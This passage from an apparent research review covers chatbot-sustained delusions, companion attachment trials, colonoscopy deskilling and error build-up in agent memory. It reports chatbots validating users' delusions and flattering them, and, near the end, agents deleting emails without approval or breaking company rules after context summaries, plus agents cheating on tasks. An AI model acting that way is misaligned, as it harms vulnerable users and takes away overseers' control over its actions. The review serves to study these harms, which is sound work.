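| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 1.7 | 0.38 |
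| User to own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 2.1 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 2.6 | 1.09 |

A delusional message from the user has the largest immediate effect, but that effect nearly disappears within two or three turns. The chatbot's influence on itself lasts more than five times as long, so it accumulates. Averaged over all messages, it is almost three times as large as any other influence.

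The estimates for a typical participant show how the chatbot's earlier replies keep a spiral going. If nothing earlier in the conversation was delusional, the chatbot has about a 7 per cent chance of endorsing a delusion in a given reply. One delusional reply raises the chance for the next to about 16 per cent. After a long unbroken run of them, the chance reaches about 80 per cent, even if the user has stopped sending delusional messages. One reply that endorses no delusion then lowers it only to about 60 per cent. Users' own earlier messages affect their later ones less strongly. After a comparable run of delusional messages, a typical user would have about an even chance of sending another.

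Delusions can build up partly because a chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier answers, and tends to stay consistent with them. Developers usually want this consistency. Mehta and colleagues conclude that testers should check whether a chatbot can recover after a bad reply as well as whether it avoids giving one. Researchers have begun to build tests of delusion-linked behaviour, such as *DelusionEval* (2026).

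To test whether the chatbot affects the user at all, Mehta and colleagues removed that pathway from the model and refitted it, and the fit became much worse. This is evidence of Granger causality, which means that one series of events improves predictions of another beyond what the second's own past allows. It doesn't prove that the chatbot influences the user, because something outside the conversation may drive both. Suppose a user is entering a manic episode and sleeping less each night. He asks wilder questions and gets wilder answers, and his next messages are wilder still because he is getting more ill. The chatbot's answers would then predict his messages without influencing them.

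The model that labelled each message also read the three messages before it, which could make neighbouring labels agree more often than the messages do.

The influence model starts again from zero with each new conversation. It describes momentum over a handful of turns, and its longest-lasting pathway remained detectable for 17 chatbot messages. Whatever builds up over months must therefore pass from one conversation to the next by another route, such as the user's own convictions or the chatbot's persistent memory. Some people also carried it over manually. One of Moore and colleagues' participants got a ritual text from the chatbot that was meant to preserve its personality, and pasted it into one new conversation after another.

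### Months to develop or months to recognise

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyses the largest collection of personal accounts, 185 reports that the Human Line Project gathered through its website between August 2025 and February 2026. People who said they had been harmed wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the rest. Pairs of raters with clinical experience found delusions in 102 reports (55.1 per cent), and in about half of those the chatbot had validated the beliefs. Social isolation featured in 56.8 per cent of all reports, and four reports described a death by suicide.

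The median length of chatbot use was 12 months and the median length of symptoms was four. The first figure covers all the time a person had been using a chatbot, including months of ordinary use before anything went wrong and, in some cases, months of illness afterwards. It therefore doesn't measure the onset delay, the time from first use until the harm begins. Someone could use a chatbot harmlessly for eleven months and then develop a delusion within two weeks.

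Subtracting the median length of symptoms (four months) from the median length of use (12 months) doesn't show that harm took eight months to develop, because the two medians mostly describe different people. The affected people wrote 59 of the 64 reports that gave a length of use, while someone else wrote 67 of the 84 that gave a length of symptoms. Thirty people also still had symptoms at the time of the report, so their illnesses will have lasted longer than the reported length.

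Only 86 reports included the date the harm began, and those dates cluster in the second and third quarters of 2025. The cluster suggests that something changed for many users at once. People started using chatbots at different times, so if delusions developed only after a fixed number of months of exposure, the dates would be spread out. Morrin and colleagues mention two possible changes from April 2025, the flattering GPT-4o update and a feature that let ChatGPT draw on earlier chats.

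But chatbot use was also growing, and part of the cluster may be due to the survey's timing. The survey opened in August 2025, when the previous few months were fresh in people's minds and newspapers were full of similar stories. Harm that began late in 2025 had little time to come to light before the survey closed.

Cases vary widely in speed. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who reached an emergency department after a week of worsening behaviour. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) describes users who drift into delusion or suicidal crisis over days or weeks, often through hundreds of exchanges. In two slower cases it recounts, a 16-year-old in California died by suicide after months of conversation with ChatGPT, and a 56-year-old man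 killed his mother and himself after months in which ChatGPT had appeared to validate his belief that she was poisoning him.

*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to hospital after seven days of acute symptoms, including total insomnia and the belief that she had great powers. When they confiscated her phone, they found thousands of messages exchanged with a chatbot, dating back three months. The chatbot had falsely told her that someone she was romantically interested in returned her feelings, and had suggested that she had supernatural powers. Anyone who had seen the messages could have noticed the danger before her illness became obvious. The dates alone don't show whether she already believed the chatbot in the first month.

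Delusions are also hard to detect because a person who has lost insight does not think anything is wrong, and one who has withdrawn from friends has fewer people around to notice. In Morrin and colleagues' survey, relatives and friends described loss of insight in 60 per cent of their reports, while the affected people described it in only 22 per cent of theirs.

Society has been even slower to recognize the problem. Au Yeung and colleagues cite a 2023 article in which the psychiatrist Søren Østergaard asked whether chatbots might generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. Widespread press reports followed in 2025, and systematic studies of transcripts did not appear until 2026. Au Yeung and colleagues point out that the knowledge needed to deal with the problem is split between clinicians, who see the patients but not the inside of the model, and developers, who see the conversation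 logs but lack a clinical framework for interpreting them.

The evidence suggests that these delusions often develop within weeks and sometimes over months, and that several more months can pass before anyone outside the family hears of them. It does not support a typical onset delay of a year. Measuring the delay properly would require three dates for each person: when they first used a chatbot, when they began using it intensively, and when the belief took hold.

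### Did the chatbots cause the delusions?

A rival explanation is that the illness would have come anyway, and the delusions are about chatbots because people who are becoming psychotic today talk to chatbots. Delusions have long borrowed from the technology of their time. Moore and colleagues mention a classic 1919 paper on patients with schizophrenia who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them, in one case through invisible wires attached to the bed. Radio and television later featured in delusions without necessarily causing them.

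Many reported cases fit this account. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) includes a 41-year-old man with an earlier drug-induced psychosis who had been sleeping very little and taking anabolic supplements. It also includes a 26-year-old woman who, after 36 hours without sleep and a return to stimulants, came to believe that she could digitally resurrect a dead sibling. Her psychosis came back three months later, but by then she had stopped her antipsychotic medication, restarted stimulants and kept using chatbots intensively, so the relapse had three possible causes.

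Among the people who wrote to the Human Line Project about themselves, 55 per cent reported an earlier psychiatric diagnosis. Across all 185 reports the figure is 32 per cent, an underestimate because the form for relatives and friends did not ask about earlier diagnoses.

*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) notes documented cases both among people with earlier psychotic or mood disorders and among people with no psychiatric past. The cases without a psychiatric past do not refute the rival view, since every psychotic illness has a first episode and many begin without warning.

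Hospital records avoid one weakness of the surveys, their reliance on volunteers. For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026), Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at a Tennessee medical centre between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of 17 psychotic patients who had used AI for neutral purposes such as recipes.

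The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and triggered new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. They based these judgements on clinicians' notes and counted a case as AI psychosis only if the notes showed chatbot use making the psychosis worse. So the study can suggest who is vulnerable, but not how often the chatbot was to blame. It will also have missed every patient whose clinician never asked about chatbots.

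A chatbot can cause psychosis in someone who was already predisposed to it, which complicates the dispute. Suppose 100 heavy users are all predisposed, and ten would fall ill within a year without a chatbot but 15 do with one. All 15 have the family history, sleepless nights or earlier diagnosis that the rival view predicts, yet five of them would have stayed well without the chatbot. No one could tell which five from their individual case histories. In other cases, the chatbot might make an illness that would have happened anyway start earlier or last longer.

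Reports from people who came forward show that such episodes happen, but not how often, because nobody knows how many people use chatbots just as intensively and stay well, and dramatic cases are the most likely to reach a journalist or a medical journal. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Au Yeung and colleagues calculate is roughly 560,000 people a week. Nobody outside the company has checked the estimate, and it includes no comparison to show how many of those people would have been unwell without ChatGPT.

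The logs, together with Mehta and colleagues' model, make it likely that chatbots help to sustain delusional talk once it has begun. The logs provide much less evidence about whether chatbots make a healthy person ill, since every participant had already suffered a delusional episode when the researchers received them.

Randomly assigning people to use a delusion-reinforcing chatbot for months would be unethical. Morrin and Au Yeung's group instead proposes that clinicians record suspected cases as they arise, ask patients to donate their transcripts, and link the transcripts to health records. The group also proposes supervised experiments in which volunteers talk briefly to more or less sycophantic chatbots and researchers measure how certain the volunteers become. When a company replaces a model, it could switch randomly chosen groups of users at different times, and researchers could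 compare how often crises occur in each group.

Any such study would need to be large. The 28 cases at the Tennessee centre amount to about one patient in 7,700 over more than three years, so a study of a few thousand ordinary patients might include no cases. Recruiting people who already use chatbots for hours a day would raise the chance of including some. Milder changes, such as growing attachment to a chatbot, affect far more people, and researchers have been able to study them in randomised trials.

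## Attachment, loneliness and lost skills under prolonged use

Becoming dependent on a chatbot or rusty at a skill takes time, so neither can happen in a single conversation. People get used to whatever charmed them at the start, which psychologists call habituation. They may also form an attachment, a bond for which Harvard's D3 Institute lists four signs: wanting to stay close, distress at separation, turning to the other party for comfort, and drawing enough security from the bond to manage on one's own. Time with a chatbot can displace time with friends and family, and someone who hands a task over to a machine stops practising it.

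Users can go through all of this while rating every conversation highly, so researchers have to follow the same people over time.

### A warm chatbot after twenty sessions

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran two randomised trials with British adults, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They first built a chatbot with adjustable warmth, using Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, as it produces a reply. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to push the model's behaviour in one direction. Their vector made the model more relationship-seeking, so it joked, simulated emotions, claimed to have had personal experiences and showed interest in the user. The researchers multiplied the vector by a number,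 λ, before adding it. The chatbot was warmest at λ = 1, behaved normally at 0, and was cold and formal at −1.

In the main trial, 2,028 people talked to one of five versions of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89 per cent finished. The researchers also randomly assigned whether each person discussed personal and emotional matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot could draw on earlier conversations. In the second trial, 1,506 other people had one conversation and answered the final questions a month later.

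After the first session, people rated the warm chatbots (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, at the end of the month, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm chatbots fell by about 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. The warm chatbots seemed no more helpful than the cold ones throughout the month.

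The researchers also tracked attachment by asking people each week how sad they felt when their conversations ended, a measure they call separation distress. It rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and faster for the warmer versions. Over the whole month it was 6 points higher with warm chatbots than with cold ones. People's sense that the chatbot understood them fell by 1.7 points a week, also faster for the warmer versions. Most of the rise in distress came in the last week, when participants were about to lose their daily conversations. The rise is therefore weak evidence that attachment grew steadily, but it suggests that a bond may be hard to see until something threatens it.

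Developers usually train models on preferences that people express after a short exchange, and those preferences would have strongly favoured the warm chatbot. After four weeks, people still found it slightly more engaging, but it had no measurable effect on their health. The estimated effect on emotional health (a combined score for depression, anxiety and well-being) was zero, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. The effect on loneliness and social connection was also close to zero.

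Early results were even more misleading about the choice of topic. Emotional conversations were 2.6 points more engaging than political ones at first, but this advantage shrank by 0.22 points per session. At that rate, political conversations would have become more engaging after about twelve sessions and stayed ahead for the rest of the month. People who discussed their feelings also finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Comparison with the single-session trial suggests that political conversations helped a little and emotional ones made no difference, but this evidence is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials.

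Some effects appeared only after repeated use. Compared with a cold chatbot, four weeks with a warm one raised people's intention to seek AI companionship in future by about 6 points and their belief that AI systems really are conscious by about 5 points. Warmth had no significant effect on either in the single-session trial.

Persistent memory of earlier conversations left most outcomes unchanged, although participants could tell whether their chatbot remembered them. Warm chatbots without memory still seemed more personalised than cold ones.

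Psychologists distinguish between liking something and wanting it. The two usually go together, but in addiction people can want something more while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by how their liking and wanting changed over the month, and 23 per cent showed this pattern. Random fluctuations could put about a quarter of people in each of the four possible groups, so the comparison between randomised groups is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. Among those who also discussed emotional matters instead of politics, it was one more for every 11.

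Kirk and colleagues do not call this addiction, because addicts persist despite harm to their health or livelihood, and the trial found no such harm. Dependence on an addictive drug also tends to increase with the dose, whereas people were most drawn to a moderately warm chatbot (λ = 0.5) and disliked the warmest one. Commercial models are not far from that moderate level. When Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, the median 2025 model corresponded to λ = 0.28.

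The trial may understate the effects on people who choose to spend hours a day with AI companions, because its participants were a cross-section of adults paid to talk for ten minutes at most. It also used a much smaller model than the leading ones.

### Giving people a chatbot, or taking it away

Other trials that gave people a chatbot for a few weeks have also found little overall effect on loneliness. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days talking to Replika, a companion app, or playing word games. Among the 155 who finished, loneliness and social health did not differ significantly between the groups. The Replika users reported a stronger desire for company and support after one and two weeks, but the difference had disappeared by day 21. Those who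 saw the chatbot as more humanlike believed it had affected their relationships more, mostly for the better, but their scores on the social health questionnaire did not show this effect.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a larger trial, in which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks. They compared text with two styles of voice, and personal conversations with impersonal and open-ended ones. According to the revised paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, none of the assigned conditions significantly affected loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever condition they were in.

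The last result does not establish cause, because the researchers assigned the type of conversation but let participants decide how much to talk. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have talked more. Everyone also had a chatbot, so the trial could not show whether four weeks of using any chatbot was better or worse than using none.

Some studies have found benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports experiments in which a companion relieved loneliness about as well as contact with another person. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which students became less lonely over a semester whether or not they had access to a well-being app called Flourish, but those with access improved faster. Tools built to hold attention may well have different effects. A chatbot could also comfort people in the short term and still harm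 them over time, because someone who feels better after talking to it has less reason to ring a friend.

Trials like these recruit people and start them on a chatbot, so they cannot measure the effects of a habit that took a year to form. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead recruited 625 Americans who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT any messages.

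The two-week group's loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more than the one-day group's, and they also met more people in person and felt better supported. Two weeks after the experiment ended, when they were free to use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Few of these people had been using ChatGPT as a companion. About 84 per cent said they used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2 per cent of the topics in the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection.

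Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that people used to ask one another for help with such tasks. During the two weeks, some participants asked relatives for recipes or worked through ideas with colleagues, which also gave them company. The difference in daily social contact between the groups widened over the fortnight, which fits a gradual return to old habits. But only 7.7 per cent of the written responses in the two-week group explicitly mentioned turning to people instead of AI, and 42 per cent described little or no change in social life.

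The longer someone had held a ChatGPT account, the more their loneliness fell when they gave up AI. The number of minutes they had been using it each day made no difference. If the length of time someone has used AI matters more than how much they use it each day, a study of new users could miss the effect even if they used it heavily.

The researchers could not assign account age at random, however. People who joined in 2022 may differ from those who joined last spring in their jobs, ages or friends, and any of these might explain why giving up AI affected the earlier group more. The sample also left out the lightest users, since everyone in it used ChatGPT daily.

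The main result also needs replication. Zhao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, but the effect they found was a third of that. Participants knew whether they were abstaining, so some may have reported feeling more sociable because they expected to. They also had to be willing to give up AI for 40 dollars a week, which probably excluded the most dependent users. In the two-week group, 86 per cent completed the final survey, compared with 74 per cent of the one-day group, perhaps because the one-day group stood to earn far less. Reweighting the data to account for this difference gave similar estimates.

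Abstaining had no significant effect on mood or general psychological well-being, in line with the null results of Kirk and colleagues. Participants reported feeling more competent and more in control of their lives, but only at the follow-up two weeks after the experiment ended.

### Following users for a year

No study has randomly assigned people to use or go without an AI companion for a year. The studies that last that long are observational, so researchers have to infer cause and effect from what people chose to do.

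In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and they had come to use them more for companionship and confide in them more. People who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others reported lower well-being.

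The associations are small. People whose use was one standard deviation more intense at the first survey had later well-being about 0.03 lower, through continued use. Apart from this indirect association, initial use did not significantly predict well-being a year later once the researchers controlled for initial well-being.

The direction of cause is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues asked about current chatbot use, time with other people and well-being in the same second survey, so their data can't show which of the three changed first. Suppose a man's marriage breaks down six months after the first survey. By the second, he sees fewer people, feels worse and talks to a chatbot every evening. His answers would fit the theory that chatbots displace human contact, although the breakup came first. A third survey in the middle of the year might have helped show which change came earlier.

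Another limitation is that 743 participants did not return. About 60 per cent of the original participants had left the recruitment platform, so the researchers could not contact them. Those who did return had lower well-being at the start and had used chatbots less intensively than those who did not, so the study lost many of the heavy users it most needed. To compensate, Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction, which uses each person's first answers to estimate how likely they were to return and adjusts the results accordingly. This can account for differences recorded in the first survey, but not for a user who became seriously unwell in the eighth month and stopped answering surveys.

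When the study began, every participant had used Character.AI for at least a month, and half had used it for more than a year. The sample therefore left out people who had already tried it, felt worse and stopped.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year, which made them better able to separate cause from effect. When they measured emotional isolation with a single question, increased use of chatbots for company predicted increased loneliness later. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

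Lonely people may turn to chatbots and become somewhat lonelier as a result. But the result that suggests harm depends on one survey question, and Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. Repeated surveys also can't rule out a third factor, such as a move to a new city, that raises both loneliness and chatbot use.

Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes research on Reddit posts by Replika users. The users came to write more about relationships, but also showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than comparison groups. In interviews, users said they had often turned to a companion during loneliness, grief or a break-up, so some of the distress may have come from whatever led them to the app.

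Overall, the evidence supports a small effect on loneliness among established users, and the deactivation experiment is the best evidence for it. The evidence does not support the claim that chatbots make most people's lives worse within a few weeks or months. These averages provide almost no information about the minority who have severe reactions, including people caught in delusional spirals.

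### Skills that fade while performance improves

Skills lost through lack of practice are especially hard to notice, because the tool that causes the loss also makes up for it. The clearest test so far comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors' performance is usually measured by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. In 44 randomised trials, the rate averaged 44.7 per cent with the software and 36.7 per cent without it.

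Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied how well doctors performed colonoscopies without AI after they had begun using it. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 but still carried out some colonoscopies without it. In the three months before the change, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies done without AI. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4 per cent of 648 such colonoscopies. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients. Zhou (2025) reviews the study in detail in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

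The researchers did not randomise the periods, so something else may have changed between them. The later patients included fewer women, but that should have raised the detection rate, since doctors find adenomas more often in men. Zhou, a gastroenterologist, still considers differences between the two groups a major concern, because the researchers could adjust only for those they had recorded. For instance, it is unclear how the centres chose which patients would be examined without AI. If they chose simpler cases, the rate would have fallen with no loss of skill. The study also did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could strongly affect what they find.

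The doctors found advanced adenomas as often as before, and the number of cancers barely changed (six before, eight after), so whatever they were missing was probably small. It also seems unlikely that doctors with an average of 28 years' experience could lose so much skill in three months. Their habits could change faster. Eye-tracking research has found that doctors' eyes travel a shorter distance when the software is on, which suggests that they wait for it to mark something. They might keep looking this way in examinations without it.

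A Norwegian trial offers some support for that reading. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Among the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3 per cent before they had the software and 27.2 per cent after its removal. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the software, then fell to 36.3 per cent after its removal. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the less experienced group's final share was not significantly different from its first. Three doctors in each group got worse,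 and the other seven stayed the same or improved.

The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some examinations when researchers measured their performance in others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using the software. Their measure also excludes polyps under 5 millimetres, so it could have missed a decline limited to detecting those. Some of the less experienced doctors performed only a few examinations in the final phase.

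In Japanese data covering three years, doctors maintained or improved their detection rates in unaided examinations, which argues against a lasting loss of skill. But *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about those data, points out that doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers more often without the software than with it. The letter suggests that the software draws attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. The detection rate would not reveal this, because it counts a tiny adenoma the same as a large one.

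The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI in only one study, the Polish one. In a published reply, the study's investigators call it hypothesis-generating. In a letter printed alongside that reply, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". Doctors who no longer need to scan every frame may put their effort into inspecting hidden corners of the bowel, which could be worthwhile as long as they can still manage when the software fails.

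Results achieved with AI don't show whether staff could manage without it, because those results may keep improving while unaided skill declines. The letter therefore recommends that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular sessions with the software switched off. These sessions would reveal a loss of skill sooner. Without them, a hospital might not discover the loss until the system fails.

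### Grief when a companion changes

Attachment to a chatbot can stay hidden until the company changes the product. A user may talk happily to the same companion for two years, and neither the user nor the company would have reason to suspect a problem.

In February 2023, the companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play after the Italian data protection authority raised concerns about minors. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) found that active users felt closer to their AI companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn its loss more than that of any other technology. A similar change came in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less sycophantic.

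*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes an analysis by De Freitas and colleagues of 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after the two updates. The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 per cent on the Replika forum and from 20 to 33 per cent on ChatGPT's. Some users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become someone else. Of the posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20 per cent on the Replika forum and 15 per cent on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

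People described a software update as a bereavement, which goes beyond the ordinary annoyance that an unpopular update to any product causes. Their posts are not diagnoses, though, and people who post on a forum about a chatbot are unlikely to be typical of its users. De Freitas points out that attachment is not a harm in itself, because it can give people security and support. The danger is that a company can take that support away overnight.

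Attachment complicates iterative deployment. OpenAI had good reasons to make its model less sycophantic, since flattery can do harm over long conversations, but the change was most likely to hurt the users who had grown most attached to the old model's warmth. After protests, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option, and later set 13 February 2026 as the date for its final withdrawal, according to The Decoder. If OpenAI had acted after a month, fewer people would have had time to become attached.

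Developers could test for separation distress before they impose a separation on all their users. At the end of the four-week trial, Kirk and colleagues let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44 per cent chose to. Those participants reported separation distress of 66 points, against 36 for the others. A company could offer volunteers a short, supervised break from a companion and see who struggles, though it would have to test people who had used the product for months. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) predicts that companion relationships will end more often as new rules to protect vulnerable users lead companies to change or close their services. It also found that no platform had yet deliberately designed a way to end these relationships.

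## Errors that accumulate in long-running AI agents

The model inside an AI agent usually stays the same while the agent works, but the text stored around it changes, and errors can build up in that text for weeks before anyone notices.

An agent with persistent memory works in a loop. It acts, for example by paying an invoice, and the program around the model, called the harness, records what happened. When the record outgrows the context window, a model writes a summary to replace it. The harness also saves selected facts and lessons to persistent memory. For the next task, it retrieves the entries that seem relevant, and the agent acts on them.

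The bookkeeping agent from the first section shows how an error survives this loop. In its first week it reads a quarterly insurance bill for £900 and saves the cost as £900 a month. A week later it retrieves that entry for a forecast, which also goes into the record. At the end of the month, a summary of the record lists £900 a month among the firm's fixed costs. If the owner corrects the original entry, the error remains in the forecast and the summary, and the agent may retrieve either next time.

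*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies three points where errors can enter: when an agent takes in information, when it rewrites what it has stored, and when it retrieves that information. Mistakes persist and add up in a system that rewrites its own memory, whereas a system that only looks things up in a fixed collection makes a mistake in one answer at a time. The framework is conceptual and includes no measurements, but other researchers have measured several of these errors separately.

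### Instructions lost in repeated summaries

Engineers call the replacement of a long record with a summary compaction. Suppose each summary keeps a given instruction with probability q, and nothing restores the instruction once a summary has left it out. The chance that it survives n summaries is then q^n. With q = 0.98 and n = 50,

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36

so the instruction has only a 36 per cent chance of surviving. A tester who checked a single summary would find it missing just once in 50 attempts. An agent that summarised its work twice a day would reach its fiftieth summary in 25 days. For a 90 per cent chance of surviving that long, each summary would have to keep the instruction with a probability of about 0.998.

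Measured rates are often much lower than 0.98. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) identified 269 constraints that programmers had set in 44 real sessions with coding agents. The next summary kept 81 per cent of them. At that rate, an instruction would have a 35 per cent chance of surviving five summaries, though a programmer may repeat one that matters.

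The formula also assumes that every summary is equally likely to lose a rule. Salle and colleagues had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. If each later summary had dropped the remaining rules at the same rate as the first, hardly any would have survived to the tenth, but about a third did. Differences between models probably explain much of the gap. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules on average, and those by Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.51.

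A developer who watched only the agents' scores could easily miss the loss of the rules, because more frequent summarising barely changed performance for the two models with the largest context windows. Agents can reread their files to find out what they are building, but the rules existed only in the conversation. The same pattern appeared in the real sessions, where summaries dropped 6 per cent of the descriptions of what to build, but 36 per cent of the instructions on how to work and 37 per cent of those on what to leave alone.

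Agents can violate instructions that are lost when their context is compacted into a summary. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. It deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions before compaction. Afterwards, when a scripted user told it to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the instruction. Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13.

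Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave agents from seven model families rules such as never emailing anyone outside the company, then asked them to break the rules. None did while the rule was in their context. After the context was summarised once, they broke it in 30 per cent of trials, and in a separate experiment violations rose to 78 per cent over four rounds of summarising. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules but by only 6 for prohibitions that models tend to observe anyway, such as not disclosing personal data. A safety test that covered only the second kind would miss most of the problem. But Chen kept the summaries very short, and looser word limits produced fewer violations.

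Rules lost in summaries don't explain every violation. In Salle and colleagues' experiments, agents began to cheat before the first summary. An agent that is already breaking a rule may also be less likely to include it in its summary.

### Lessons that reproduce their own mistakes

Some agents also store lessons from past tasks, and a wrong lesson can return after someone deletes it. Suppose the bookkeeping agent concludes that suppliers always accept late payment, and pays several bills late. The owner deletes the lesson, but the records still show the late payments with no complaints. The next time the agent looks for lessons in its records, it may reach the same conclusion.

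Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. They tested three openly available models on simulated household chores, online shopping and school science experiments. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks, then attempted tasks it had not seen. Agents that stored only raw records of their work succeeded in 53.5 per cent of the new tasks on average, compared with 49.0 per cent for those that stored only lessons and 49.3 per cent for those that stored both.

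These averages show that stored lessons can be worse than the records behind them, but they don't show that errors pass from one lesson to later ones. To look for this, the researchers flagged any lesson whose use was associated with a success rate at least 5 percentage points lower. In most of six settings, lessons drawn from work done under a flagged lesson were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. This is only an association. An agent might retrieve certain lessons mainly on hard tasks, which would make both those lessons and the lessons drawn from that work look harmful. The paper also gives no counts for the groups it compares.

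In a test on 30 app-based tasks, an agent succeeded in 23 per cent without lessons, 40 per cent with correct lessons and 20 per cent with deliberately wrong ones. With the wrong lessons, it completed about one fewer task than it did with none. The experiment was too short to show whether this small loss would grow.

### Facts that go out of date

An entry in an agent's memory can be correct when the agent saves it and wrong three months later. If a firm's landlord raises the rent in May, the old figure may appear in twenty entries and the new one in a single email. *From Storage to Experience*, a survey by Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), points out that outdated knowledge often causes failures without any obvious sign, because an old entry can still look highly relevant to the task.

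Better retrieval would solve only part of the problem, because an agent can have the current fact in its context and still act on a stale or incomplete version. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu et al., 2026) calls this "state drift." A model given all the necessary evidence for 306 questions got 36 wrong, and judges from two model families attributed 16 of those errors to state drift. That figure is probably an upper limit, because human annotators tended to attribute fewer errors to state drift.

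Fan and colleagues wrote 234 scenarios in which facts change over a long series of conversations. They designed the scenarios so that shortcuts, such as trusting the figure mentioned most often, give the wrong answer. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best existing method answered 20.5 per cent correctly. Their method reached 36.3 per cent by marking old facts as superseded and flagging everything that depended on them for review. In the rent example, it would withdraw the old figure and flag the annual budget calculated from it. The scenarios are deliberately difficult, so agents in ordinary use probably make such mistakes less often.

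### Preferences that leak into other tasks

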